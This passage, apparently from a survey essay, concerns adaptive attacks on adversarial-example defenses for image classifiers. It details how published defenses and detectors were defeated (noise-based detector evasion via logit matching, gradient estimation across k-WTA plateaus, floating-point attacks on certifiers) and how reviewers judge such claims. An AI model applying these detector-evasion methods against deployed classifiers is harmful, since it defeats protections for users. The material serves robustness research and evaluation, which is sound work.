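| Robust sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Typical attack changes 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defense |
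| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Gives each class a fixed target | Accuracy from 24% to under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives several networks different yes-or-no tasks | Accuracy from 57% to under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains networks to disagree about wrong answers | Accuracy from 48.4% to 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | Accuracy from 13.5% to 1.5%, with under a third of the budget |
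| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | Typical change of 46 units, against 41 with no defense |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others | Accuracy from 57% to 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | Accuracy from 35% to 15%, or from 50% to 32% with adversarial training |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a detector for each class | Accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version, 55% to 37% in another |
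| Turning a weakness into a strength | Checks how the image responds to noise and to an attack | Accuracy to 0%, with no attack detected |

Some defenses kept part of their robustness. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original tests had been too weak, not to reduce accuracy to 0% in every case. They allow that some of these ideas may have merit.

### Simple attacks on complicated defenses

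Tramèr and colleagues drew seven themes, numbered T0 to T6, from the thirteen cases. T0 is to keep the attack simple, because a simple attack is easier to fix when it fails.

The detector in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* accepts an image if random noise barely changes the prediction and a short attack can easily change it. Clean images usually meet both conditions. A strongly misclassified image is too hard to change, while one that has barely crossed into the wrong class is too sensitive to noise. The detector's designers tried to evade both checks with a four-term loss, two terms of which involved simulating a further attack step.

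Tramèr and colleagues needed only to search along the line between an image and a strongly misclassified version they had made of it. Each point on the line was a blend of the two. If a blend resisted noise but its class was too hard to change, they moved closer to the boundary between the classes. If its class was easy to change but it was sensitive to noise, they moved away from the boundary. They halved the remaining range each time and soon found a blend that resisted noise and whose class was easy to change.

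T1 is to attack the whole defense, or something very close to it. The paper that introduced the Fourier defense used adversarial images made for the bare classifier and showed that compressing them restored the right answers. It claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits even if an attacker changed 55 pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 could be enough to change which digit a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues wrote the compression as differentiable code and ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together. This attack needed to change no more pixels than an attack on an undefended model.

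Attacking a slightly simplified copy of a defense sometimes works better than attacking the defense itself. The error-correcting codes defense passed its outputs through functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. The defense's original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image plain gray. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and changed the loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20% at a budget of 0.031. They brought it under 5% by attacking toward each wrong class, restarting five times and keeping any successful image found along the way.

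T2 is to find the parts of a defense that matter. The generative classifier runs three networks and adds four scores for each class, and a separate detector rejects unusual results. Tramèr and colleagues compared the scores and found that only one varied much between classes. PGD on that score alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. To fool the detector as well, they made the image's internal features match those of a clean image from another class. They also noticed that the version for handwritten digits misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time because of its randomness, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

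The other themes are to choose an objective that makes the attack easier (T3), make sure that a higher loss means a better attack (T4), try different ways of optimizing the loss (T5), and use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training (T6).

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) designed the defense in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* to destroy gradients. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps only the largest tenth of its values. Suppose there is room for one more value, and the next two in size are 0.501 and 0.500. Raising the second by 0.002 means it is kept instead of the first, so the next layer suddenly receives a signal through different weights. These jumps are so close together that almost any small change to the image causes some.

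Xiao and colleagues knew how Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defenses, and argued that BPDA would not work against theirs because an attacker would have to approximate every layer and the errors would build up. They reported a robust accuracy of 50.7% with adversarial training (Tramèr and colleagues give it as 50.0%), compared with 43.6% for the same network with ordinary layers.

They also looked for a known sign of masking, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. They made adversarial images on a separately trained copy of the network, found that these succeeded less often than gradient-based attacks, and took this as reassuring. Tramèr and colleagues object that two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside. Attacks transferred from one to the other typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less under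 attack.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then plotted the model's output along a random direction from an image. The output was nearly flat, jumped, and was flat again, all within a change of 0.1%.

These plateaus are like the flat steps of a staircase, where a climber can still find the way up by comparing heights several steps away on either side. The new attack similarly estimated the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 random changes to the image. If the loss averages 2.3 at points where a certain pixel is brighter and 1.9 where it is darker, the attack brightens that pixel, regardless of the gradient at the image itself.

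With this estimate, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0%. Like thermometer encoding, the defense had made adversarial training worse. This is the reason for T6. ME-Net had the same problem, reaching 32% accuracy with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives over 40%.

Tramèr and colleagues adapted the attack by finding out why PGD failed and switching to another known method, estimating slopes from random samples, which avoided the problem. In the other twelve cases, they also found that the necessary tools already existed but the defenses' inventors had not used them well.

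### Evading a detector

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a detector based on the idea that adding random noise to an adversarial image tends to shift its logits back toward the true class. The detector compares the logits before and after adding noise and flags the image if any other class gains too much on the predicted one. It caught 99% of adversarial images generated with PGD and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of clean ones.

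Roth and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it. They borrowed a method that Carlini and Wagner had used against an earlier randomized detector, and computed each PGD step from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the adversarial images, with false alarms on 4.5% of clean images. They found this attack more effective than the others they tried, including one that computed gradients through the detector itself.

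To see why it failed, Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's measurement into two parts. For a predicted class y and another class i, it is

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

where z gives the logits and δ is random noise. The second part, s₂, is the predicted class's lead over class i before noise, and the first part is minus its average lead afterward. The measurement is therefore the lead that the class loses to noise. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when this exceeds 2. The following invented figures show how different images would fare:

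| Image | Lead before noise | Lead after noise | Lead lost | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Ordinary PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Yes |
| PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 36 | 4 | Yes |
| Attack that imitates a clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 | No |

PGD makes the wrong class's lead as large as it can, so even a version that resists noise leaves the lead abnormally large. That is why averaging over noise had not been enough for Roth and colleagues, who had kept the ordinary PGD objective. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective (T3). They picked a clean image from another class and altered the original until its logits matched that image's logits as closely as possible. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When they also averaged the new objective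 over noise, the detector caught none.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. They made each adversarial image's logits match the average logits of clean images in the target class, both with and without noise. The detector then caught at most 2.2% of adversarial images, even when set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean images.

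The method may not work on every classifier. Earlier research found it hard to match logits in this way on adversarially trained networks, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would protect such a network.

### Consistent losses

A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack (T4). With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if it finds the highest possible value. This is a different fault from gradient masking, which makes a high value hard to find.

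Suppose an attack must fool both a classifier and a detector. Let m_c be the wrong class's lead over the true class, and let m_d be how far the image stays below the detector's alarm level. The attack succeeds only if both margins are positive. An obvious loss for the attacker to maximize is their sum:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=m_c+m_d$$

Candidate A has margins of +5 and −1, and candidate B has +1 and +1. The sum is 4 for A and 2 for B, so the attack prefers A. But A sets off the detector and fails, while B would have succeeded. The attacker can instead maximize the smaller margin:

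$$L_{\min}=\min(m_c,m_d)$$

This gives −1 for A and 1 for B, so the attack correctly ranks B above A. The minimum is positive exactly when both margins are positive.

Giving the detector more weight does not fully solve the problem. If its margin counts ten times, A scores −5 and B scores 11, which ranks them correctly. But a third candidate with margins of +50 and −1 would score 40 and beat B. The minimum can be hard to optimize because its gradient depends only on whichever margin is currently smaller, so the search may alternate between the two. Attackers therefore want a loss that is easy to optimize as well as consistent.

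Even careful researchers can choose an inconsistent loss. Asymmetrical adversarial training is a defense that trains one detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defense's inventors had done everything right and at first expected it to hold.

The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised whichever wrong-class detector score was highest. If the classifier now labels a frog as a truck but the ship detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the ship score, even though only the truck detector can accept the image.

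Tramèr and colleagues chose the target class in advance. They changed the image until the classifier preferred "truck" by a small margin, then raised the truck detector's score, returning to the classifier if the margin shrank too far. They repeated this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which is some evidence that the remaining robustness is real.

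An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, but Tramèr and colleagues used a loss based on the average of the networks' probabilities. A higher average for the wrong class does not always win more votes. If the networks give the wrong class 100%, 30% and 30%, the average is 53%, but the attack may win only one vote. If they give it 60%, 60% and 0%, the average is only 40%, but the attack wins two votes and succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues knew about this flaw but tried the loss first because it was the simplest. It reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better one.

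### Hard cases

An attack designed for a specific defense is adaptive, but its failure proves little if it runs for too few steps. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls an attack "adapted" if the attacker has full knowledge of the defense and the tools to bypass it, and uses "adaptive" for the precise tuning of the attack's settings. Most researchers use "adaptive" to mean what the paper calls "adapted". Carlini and colleagues expect an evaluation to have both properties.

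Ensemble diversity shows how much an attack's settings can matter. Its original evaluation used ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues made the steps three times as large, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. More steps made no difference, but three attempts per image lowered accuracy to 7%. They then used a different attack, which starts from a clearly misclassified image and moves back toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it lowered accuracy to 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, which would mean the attack had not converged.

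Mistakes in the code can also spoil a well-designed attack. The paper that proposed the temporal dependency defense described almost exactly the attack that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. But that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording, a setting in which any attack should eventually succeed. Its code had not been released, so nobody could find the fault. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their own version from the description, and it succeeded every time.

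A generic attack that succeeds still breaks the defense, as long as it stays within the threat model. Carlini and colleagues note that unmodified existing attacks have defeated an "unfortunately large number" of defenses. A failed attack, however, counts as evidence for the defense only if it was adaptive.

A defense may also change after an attack, and Athalye and colleagues hold that an adaptive attack must then account for the new version. They compare the final adaptive attack to test data, which researchers set aside until they finish building a model. If designers modify a defense to stop an attack and then report that the attack fails, they have tested the defense on an attack it was built to stop.

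Hosseini and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to test a detector only on attacks that don't target it. They trained a new detector on images from their own attack, and it caught 62.7% of them, with false alarms on 5% of clean images. When they added the detector's output to the attack's loss, detection fell to 1.7%. They then alternated for 25 rounds between attacking the detector and retraining it. The final detector caught 83.1% of images from the original attack but only 2.9% from the attack aimed at the detector itself, so it flagged those images less often than clean ones. They concluded that detecting adversarial images from logits is impossible, which is a broad claim to base on a single type of detector and one network without adversarial training.

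## The argument for requiring adaptive attacks, and the objections

Adaptive attacks take a lot of skilled work. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, writes that he and three colleagues spent two months breaking the thirteen defenses. Asking every author of a defense to attempt something similar needs a justification, and the usual one runs as follows:

1. A robustness claim says that no attack within the threat model succeeds. If a paper reports a robust accuracy, the claim is that no attack would push accuracy below that figure.
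2. The attacker knows how the defense works.
3. An attack that ignores the defense may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, so its failure is weak evidence.
4. The authors are well placed to find the defense's weak points.

Reviewers should therefore not accept the claim until someone, normally the authors, has made a serious attempt to refute it.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because authors have to show that something does not exist. The evidence needed to refute them depends on what they claimed. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy of 50%, which already allows half the images to fail. A single counterexample does refute a mathematical proof of robustness for a particular image.

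The premise that the attacker knows the defense is Kerckhoffs' principle. Some evidence supports the claim about authors. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. Authors already have the working code and the trained model, and they know which part of the defense is supposed to stop an attack. But this claim is still the weakest of the four premises. By Carlini's count, only three of the thirteen papers lacked a real adaptive attack, so ten sets of authors tried one and still overestimated their defense. He thinks people trained in machine learning find it hard to think like an attacker.

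### What a failed attack is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the strength of the test. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 defenses, of which 100 are robust and 900 are not, and every robust defense survives any test. A weak test, such as a standard attack with its usual settings, might let through 80% of the others, or 720. Of the 820 survivors, 100 are robust, so passing the test raises the probability that a defense is robust from 10% to only about 12%. A strong test that 10% of the others survive lets through 90. Now 100 of the 190 survivors are robust, or about 53%. In general,

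$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{survives})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,s}$$

where p is the share of proposed defenses that are robust and s is the share of the rest that survive the test.

Ten weak tests could in principle replace one strong test. If a flawed defense has a 0.8 chance of passing each weak test, and the tests fail independently, its chance of passing all ten is about 0.11. But similar attacks, like the three versions of PGD in the ensemble diversity paper, tend to fail together.

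A defense that passes the strong test is still about as likely to fail as to hold up, so it would not be very surprising if one failed a year after its authors attacked it in good faith.

### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Few real attackers seem to work the way researchers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages, which were passed to human analysts. The researchers worked through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple: 25 pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropping. The researchers concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradients, but they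 admit that only the attackers could say for certain. Their sample also excluded any attack good enough to make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, because such a page would never have reached the analysts.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defenses, which have four layers. The image and text classifiers that researchers often attack are the last layer. Earlier layers look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behavior, and a spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible. An attacker facing such a system doesn't have the model's weights or unlimited queries.

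Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) go further in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, arguing that reviewers expect defenses to be almost perfect while accepting attacks that rest on implausible assumptions. Their example is an attack from USENIX Security 2023 on a system that detects hospital staff snooping in patient records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has white-box access to the detector and knows much of the hospital's access log. An average week's log has 82,498 entries, and they estimate that a physician working every day would see about 140 of them. Anyone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector altogether.

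Most of this evidence counts against assuming white-box access, and much less against requiring adaptive attacks. A phisher who blurs a logo so that software cannot read the company's name has adapted to the defense without knowing any of the model's weights. Authors who want to stop only that kind of attacker can say so in their threat model, and reviewers can then ask for an adaptive attack by someone with the same limited access. The same applies to the remedy that Eykholt and colleagues favor, detecting attackers by their unusual queries. The natural test is an attacker who knows about the monitoring and tries to make the queries look normal.

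Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but they argue that security work costs money, so companies reasonably deal with common threats first. They also defend research on attackers with limited knowledge. Here the objection has merit, because reviewers who insist on white-box robustness from every defense will reject some that would have helped.

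### Three reasons for testing

People who complain about realism assume that a defense is meant to stop an attacker. Carlini and colleagues give two other purposes, and they distinguish all three because the right test depends on the purpose.

If a defense is meant to provide security, its threat model should describe a plausible attacker. Someone protecting a spam filter may reasonably assume that spammers cannot see its internal workings. Carlini and colleagues concede that altering road signs to confuse self-driving cars, a favorite example in the field, may matter little in practice because few people would profit from it.

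An engineer may instead want to know how badly a system can fail in an environment that nobody fully controls. The attack is then a way to search for rare failures, and it doesn't matter whether anyone would carry it out. The threat model should cover the changes the environment might produce.

The last purpose is scientific. On some tasks models match or beat people on ordinary inputs, yet changes that a person would hardly notice can reduce them to guessing. This suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. (People shown an image only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.)

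All three purposes require an estimate of a model's greatest vulnerability, so a weak attack misleads engineers and scientists as much as security teams. The case for adaptive attacks therefore holds even if criminals never use gradient-based attacks.

The engineer's reason has limits. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large, so a system without attackers may never encounter one. Robust accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. To look for such inputs, Jung and Szyller chose training images close to the border between two classes, gave each the label of the runner-up class, and trained a network on them along with the rest. They then searched for changes of at most 8/255 that would restore the original label. On one adversarially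 trained network, they succeeded for 91.10% of the images whose false label the network had learned, whereas an attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. The false labels may explain part of the gap, since it is presumably easier to make the network classify a picture of a frog as "frog" than as something else.

### When to stop, and who has a reason to try

Authors have no rule for deciding when they have attacked their defense enough. Carlini and colleagues ask them to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as the best attack requires, which no author can do for a paper. The Carlini guide includes a long checklist, but it warns that passing every item is neither necessary nor sufficient, because some useless defenses would pass them all and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not. Tramèr and colleagues say nobody can automate adaptive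 attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied.

Open-ended demands can be unfair to authors. Eykholt and colleagues complain that reviewers often suspect a weak evaluation without evidence, and that authors don't have time to run enough new experiments before they must respond. They think this discourages people from working on defenses.

Authors can at least show that their attack works by testing it on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model deliberately built to be vulnerable, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the attack fails there, its failure on the new defense is little evidence that the defense is robust. If a reviewer points out that such a check is missing, the authors can respond by running it.

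With the invented numbers, a fourth strong test would add almost nothing. The probability that a defense is robust is 53% after it passes one strong test, about 92% after two and about 99% after three. But this again assumes independent tests, and authors who overlooked a weakness the first time may well overlook it again, so a second test is worth more if outsiders carry it out. Rebuilding defenses took Athalye and colleagues a long time, and publishing the code and the trained model makes outside testing much easier. Another response is to put every defense through the same fixed test, which makes results comparable but means the attack is no longer tailored to the defense.

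Authors also have little reason to want a strong attack on their own defense. Carlini describes a researcher who has spent six months building a defense and will have nothing to publish if they break it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. He doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but he thinks that good evaluations take time and that people with limited time will not spend it on work whose best possible outcome is a negative result.

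This is a good reason for reviewers to insist on adaptive attacks, since authors would otherwise have no incentive to try them. But insisting only partly solves the problem, because an author can run an attack designed for the defense without trying hard to make it succeed. Reviewers can't see how hard the author tried, and too few of them have the expertise to judge.

Carlini also complains that, in his experience, reviewers accept a defense only if it promises excellent results under every threat model, and reject good papers that promise protection against a more limited attacker. He thinks nearly all papers making the broader promise are wrong. If he is right, favoring bold claims makes surviving the strong test weaker evidence that a defense is robust. If only 2% of the boldest defenses are robust, instead of 10%, surviving the test raises the probability of robustness to only about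 17%. Reviewers can require adaptive attacks without requiring bold claims, because an adaptive attack tests whatever protection a paper claims. A small improvement that survives a serious attack is worth more than a large one tested only against weak attacks.

### Proofs instead of attacks

A mathematical proof of robustness would remove the need to search for stronger attacks. A certified defense includes a computation that can prove that no change to a given input within the budget will alter the prediction. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which this proof succeeds.

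Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and it can come very close to the upper bound that attacks give. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easy to certify at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 36.69% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy was 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point. An adversarially trained network of the same design did better under attack, at 41.99%, but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so that network's true robust accuracy could be much lower. In exchange for being certifiable, the first network was less accurate on unaltered images, at 53.69% against 73.55% for the other.

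Melis and colleagues trained their network with the help of interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each number inside the network could take. Another method limits how fast the network's outputs can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L times d. Brau and colleagues give the resulting guarantee for the Euclidean norm, which measures a change to an image by the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The prediction stays the same within a radius of

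$$C(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

Here F gives the score of each class and y is the predicted class, so the numerator is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. With L equal to 1, a lead of 0.34 guarantees a radius of about 0.24. Without a known L, even a large lead doesn't guarantee any particular radius. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's predicted class had a lead of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it.

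Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this kind of network to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table lists the highest certified accuracies from that paper and from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, each with the same model's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
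| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | Max norm, 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | Euclidean, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The Euclidean budget of 36/255 is small. An attacker who spread it evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image could change each value by less than 1/255. For comparison, Brau and colleagues put the best uncertified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 74%, from a model trained on 300 million generated images.

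Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, can certify larger changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1.5 for a method that uses smoothing noise. However, smoothing requires running the network many times for each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

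A certificate applies only to the images and budget that were checked. It shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the model confidently classifies a frog as a truck, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every nearby image. The method also does not yet extend to every kind of network. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, contain a step whose output can change arbitrarily fast, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

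The program that issues certificates can also be wrong, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a certifier whose code other researchers had formally verified. On normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of around a millionth, far too small to matter. He then took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a million to every value in its last hidden layer. A later correction cancels the addition in exact arithmetic but leaves errors in rounded arithmetic. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray used PGD to find an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the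 same way, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

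## What conferences ask for and what reviewers let through

Few defenses come with a proof of robustness, so reviewers usually have to judge whether the authors attacked their own defense hard enough. The 2027 calls for papers for USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy don't require defense papers to include an adaptive attack. Reviewers rely instead on published advice, mainly a 2019 checklist, and on a shared expectation that most authors now try to meet. Even so, the IEEE symposium accepted defense papers in 2023 and 2024 whose own graphs contained impossible results.

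### Written rules

USENIX judges submissions on originality, relevance, scientific rigor, correctness and clarity. On a separate page about machine-learning papers, it adds one firm requirement: a threat model that covers who the attackers are, which parts of the system they can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. A robustness paper must involve an adversary who deliberately tries to make the system fail, and papers about random noise are out of scope. USENIX does not mention adaptive attacks on either page.

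The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy doesn't mention adaptive attacks in its call for papers either, though it has detailed rules on other matters. It may reject a paper without review for having the wrong margins, and an author who registers more than six papers in a cycle loses all of them. The omission can't be due to unfamiliarity with the subject, because Nicolas Papernot, one of the program chairs for 2027, helped write the 2019 checklist.

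The review procedures also limit what a reviewer can do about a missing attack. At the IEEE symposium, the committee decides whether authors may answer reviewers with new material, and they may add only what the reviewers requested. If the committee does not allow it, a reviewer who wants another attack must either reject the paper, which the authors then cannot resubmit for a year, or accept it and have the concern published with it. USENIX can accept a paper subject to changes, but only if the changes are very unlikely to make reviewers think less of the paper. A new attack that might break the defense is unlikely to meet that condition.

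Space is another limit. Both conferences allow 13 pages of main text and do not require reviewers to read appendices, where attack settings tend to appear.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues give more specific advice in their guide for reviewers and authors. The nine of them included people who had built well-known defenses and people who had broken them. Each item on their checklist would have exposed the flaw in several defenses that later failed. They sorted the items into severe flaws that can invalidate any claim, common pitfalls, and checks for special cases. They expected the typical mistakes to change, so they put the text online for others to revise.

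A precise threat model and an adaptive attack on the complete defense come near the top. These are some of the other items:

| What authors should do | Reason |
|---|---|
| Report accuracy on unaltered images | Where attacks are rare, a defense that causes more ordinary errors may not be worth having |
| If the defense can reject images, show how many clean ones it rejects at each setting | A strict enough detector catches every attack by rejecting everything |
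| Extend the graph of accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches 0% | An attack that fails even with an unlimited budget is faulty |
| Test with attacks not used in training | The network may have learned to resist only the attack it trained on |
| Attack a randomized defense with its randomness fixed | If the attack fails even then, it probably contains a mistake |
| Remove the defense and attack what remains | If the remainder still seems robust, something else is interfering with the attack |
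| Give earlier defenses the accuracy that later attacks left them | If a later attack cut 99% to 80%, the 99% was wrong from the start |
| Report every setting of the attack | Readers can see how far the authors adapted it |

One item concerns how to combine the results of several attacks. Suppose one attack fools the first five of ten images and another fools the last five. Each leaves an accuracy of 50%, and a paper that reports them in separate columns seems to describe a fairly robust model. An attacker who tries both fools all ten images. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the worst result on each image:

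$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}c(a,x_i)$$

Here A is the set of attacks, and c is 1 if the model still classifies image x_i correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise. In the example, every image has a minimum of 0, so robust accuracy is 0%.

The guide also notes that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Reviewers therefore have little reason to accept a step limit as part of the threat model, even if an author uses one to justify a short attack.

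A reviewer can check many of these items without running any code, such as whether the graph extends to 0% and whether the table includes accuracy on clean images. It is much harder to tell from a paper whether an adaptive attack was any good, because the reviewer has to imagine a better one.

Carlini and colleagues fear that people will fill in the checklist without thinking about the particular defense. This is a reasonable argument against requiring the whole checklist at conferences, though it applies less to the items that every sound evaluation must pass.

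### How many authors comply

The evidence that reviewers also expect adaptive attacks is mostly indirect and comes from what authors do. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

These shares depend on what counts as adaptive. Mixup Inference, for example, tested an attack that took some account of the defense but did not run through it, which a strict reader might not count. Tramèr and colleagues also chose their thirteen defenses from 2020 deliberately, not at random. The exact shares are therefore not very informative, but the rise is too large to be explained by how the defenses were selected.

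A much larger survey covers a related problem, defenses against backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. For *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) read 183 papers on these defenses, nearly all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences, but only 48 of the papers came from security conferences, so the gap amounts to about six papers.

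Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that authors "almost never" test such defenses against adaptive attackers, but their own count contradicts this. Their further claim, that considering an adaptive attacker does not by itself show that a defense works, is better supported. The newest of the five attacks that these papers used most is from 2021.

Reviewers at the best conferences evidently accepted about 75 backdoor defenses without an adaptive attack, so including one was not a condition of acceptance in practice. The share of papers with adaptive attacks may well be higher for defenses against adversarial examples, since backdoor research is a separate specialty with its own habits, but no count of similar size exists for them.

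### A plain gray picture

Some claims are so wrong that a reviewer can refute them without an attack, a computer or any knowledge of the defense. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains one such refutation for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

Let each pixel value run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let g be a picture in which every value is 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the range, so for any image x,

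$$\max_i |x_i-g_i|=\max_i |x_i-0.5|\le 0.5$$

An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.5 may therefore replace every image in the test set with the same gray picture. The model has to give that picture some label, say c. It is then right about the images whose true label y is c and wrong about all the others:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le P(y=c)\le \max_k P(y=k)$$

The last term is the share of the most common class. In the MNIST test set, that class is the digit 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so the limit is 11.35%. Guessing at random on the gray picture does no better, because the expected accuracy is then a weighted average of the class shares, which cannot exceed the largest share. A defense could exceed the limit only if it were allowed to reject gray pictures instead of classifying them.

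At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be 0% for any model that predicts more than one class. In practice, accuracy should collapse at much smaller budgets. Carlini and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 a change of 0.2 makes most images unrecognizable.

The argument predates 2024. It appears in the 2019 guide, and Tramèr and colleagues had already used it against the error-correcting codes defense.

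### AI-Guardian

The IEEE symposium accepted a defense called AI-Guardian for its 2023 meeting. Its designers trained a network to classify ordinary images normally, but to give a different answer when a secret pattern covers part of the image. With the pattern in place, a 3 might come out as an 8, a 5 as a 2, and so on through a secret shuffling of the labels. The defended system adds the pattern to every image it receives, runs the network and reverses the shuffling:

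$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

where t adds the pattern, f is the network and P is the shuffling. The designers assumed that attackers would have the network but not the secrets, so images altered to fool f alone would not fool g. They claimed 98% robustness.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secrets by querying the defended system, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the code under his direction. The attack had three stages:

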